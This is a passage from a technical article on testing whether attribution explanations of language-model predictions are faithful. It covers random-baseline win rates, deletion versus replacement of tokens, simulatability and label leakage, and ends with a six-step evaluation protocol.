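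Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $n$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 would keep 37.5% of the tokens on average. To keep 25%, the exponent $\alpha$ must be just under 2, which changes the scores to about 0.81, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01. Adjusting each method's scores this way preserves their ranking and makes every method keep the same number of tokens on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve.

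After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models Huang and Chan tested. The comprehensiveness results were less clear. On Mistral, the averages ranged from 0.490 for simple gradients to 0.520 for Huang and Chan's own method, with random scores at 0.499. On Llama, their method had the highest average, 0.919, compared with 0.779 for random scores, but this lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the values were several times larger than elsewhere. Over the other four datasets, their method averages 0.550, below the 0.567 for attention weights. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above 50%, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the few top-ranked words are the right ones.

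### Random explanations under two kinds of removal

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, which they released in March, test whether an explanation's top tokens preserve the prediction better than random tokens do. They keep the top 20% of the tokens, apply an operator to the rest and calculate the share of the prediction that survives:

$$\frac{s(x_r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

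Here $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(x_r)$ the score after the operation and $s(\varnothing)$ the score for an empty text. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should average about 50%.

One operator deletes the tokens that the explanation did not select. The other, retrieval infill, replaces them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, excluding tokens that indicate a label. In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, an explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a positive review. The full text scores 0.78 and the empty text scores 0.50. Deleting the other tokens gives a score of 0.72, which preserves 79% of the difference between those two scores, and a win rate of 92%. Replacing them gives a score of 0.61, which preserves 39% of the difference,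 and a win rate of 68%.

They tested seven language models with up to 8 billion weights on four English tasks. These are some of the win rates:

| Model, task and method | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews, attention | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short reviews, attention | 60.6% | 52.4% |
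| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

On Llama 3.2, attention does slightly better than the gradient when tokens are deleted but worse than random when they are replaced, while the gradient's result barely changes. Switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. In a small test on GPT-2, replacing tokens with an unknown-word symbol instead of deleting them cut attention's win rate from 59.8% to 12.9%. Rewording the prompt for short reviews moved it between 43.4% and 72.7%.

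Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these combinations "anti-faithful". That term is too strong for the half with win rates between 45% and 50%, which are barely distinguishable from chance. Some individual failures were clear. In "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient on Llama 3.1 ranked the word "a" highest and lost to every random set under both operators.

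DeYoung and colleagues did report random scores, so Basu and Chakraborty also understate what the earlier benchmark showed when they suggest that it would not reveal whether an explanation beats random tokens. Basu and Chakraborty add a distribution of random results for each example and a second operator. In 120 tests of written reasoning steps, they compared two criteria for a pass, raw comprehensiveness above 0.5 and a win rate above 55% against random sets. The criteria disagreed in 44% of the tests, and in 92% of those disagreements only the raw score passed. In one test, an explanation with a raw score of 0.95 beat only 19% of the random sets.

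Agreement between operators is better evidence than a high score on either, but it isn't proof, because both inputs are unnatural. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose a leave-one-out score that avoids gaps altogether. It compares the probability of the response $R$ given the real prompt with its average probability when token $i$ could have been any token that fits the context:

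$$A_i = \log \frac{P(R \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{other tokens}) \; P(R \mid \text{prompt with } t \text{ at } i)}$$

Suppose the response has a probability of 0.9 with "great" and 0.1 with "awful", and the context makes these words 60% and 40% likely. The weighted average is 0.58, so the score for "great" is log(0.9/0.58), or 0.44. Computing the full sum takes one model run for every token in the vocabulary, so a developer would normally have to restrict it to the most likely replacements. The score also depends on the probability the model assigns to each word in that context. If the context makes "great" nearly certain, "great" will score close to zero no matter how much the response depends on it.

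### Can an observer predict the output?

Simulatability tests measure how much an explanation helps people or a second model predict a network's output. The score is their accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

The main danger is label leakage, which occurs when an explanation reveals the network's output but not the reasons for it. If a method highlighted the first word of every review the network classified as positive and the last word of every review it classified as negative, observers would predict every output correctly after a few examples. Leakage is more ordinary with similar training examples, since an observer who sees five neighbours labelled "positive" knows what the network predicted even if it never used anything like them.

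To reduce leakage, a developer can show observers an input, the network's prediction and the explanation, then ask them to predict the network's output for an altered input, such as the same review without "great". A comparison group does the same task without the explanation. Both groups know the original prediction, so any difference in their accuracy must come from other information in the explanation.

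### A protocol

The tests fail in different ways, so a developer should run several, cheapest first:

1. **Fix the question.** Write down which output to explain, the baseline, and whether the scores should measure sensitivity or contribution. Use comprehensiveness if the explanation claims to include everything the prediction relied on, and sufficiency if it claims only to include enough.
2. **Drop methods that fail the basic checks.** Remove any method whose scores ignore the network's weights, or whose scores change when it runs again on the same input with the same settings.
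3. **Set the baselines.** Score at least 50 random selections of the same size for each input, and compute leave-one-out scores. For images, add an edge detector. A method that can't beat leave-one-out has to justify itself by being faster. Where features duplicate each other, delete them in groups as well, because leave-one-out misses them.
4. **Plant a shortcut.** Train or fine-tune a copy of the network on data with a planted feature that resembles the suspected fault. Include a rule that needs two features together. Confirm that the copy uses the rule and that a network trained on the original data can't guess it. Repeat with several seeds, and fix the method's settings at this stage. The copy isn't the network that needs explaining, so success here qualifies a method for the next step but doesn't validate its explanations of the original.
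5. **Run two kinds of removal on the original network.** For text, delete the tokens and then replace them with tokens from other examples. For images, use the average colour and then a blurred copy. Remove the same number of features for every method, and record win rates against the random selections. If the budget allows, fine-tune the final layer on altered inputs and repeat the test.
6. **Report disagreement.** Give the win rate for each kind of removal separately, with the number of inputs and the exact settings. If a method beats random selections under one kind and loses under the other, treat its faithfulness on that task as unresolved, and don't average the two figures into a pass.
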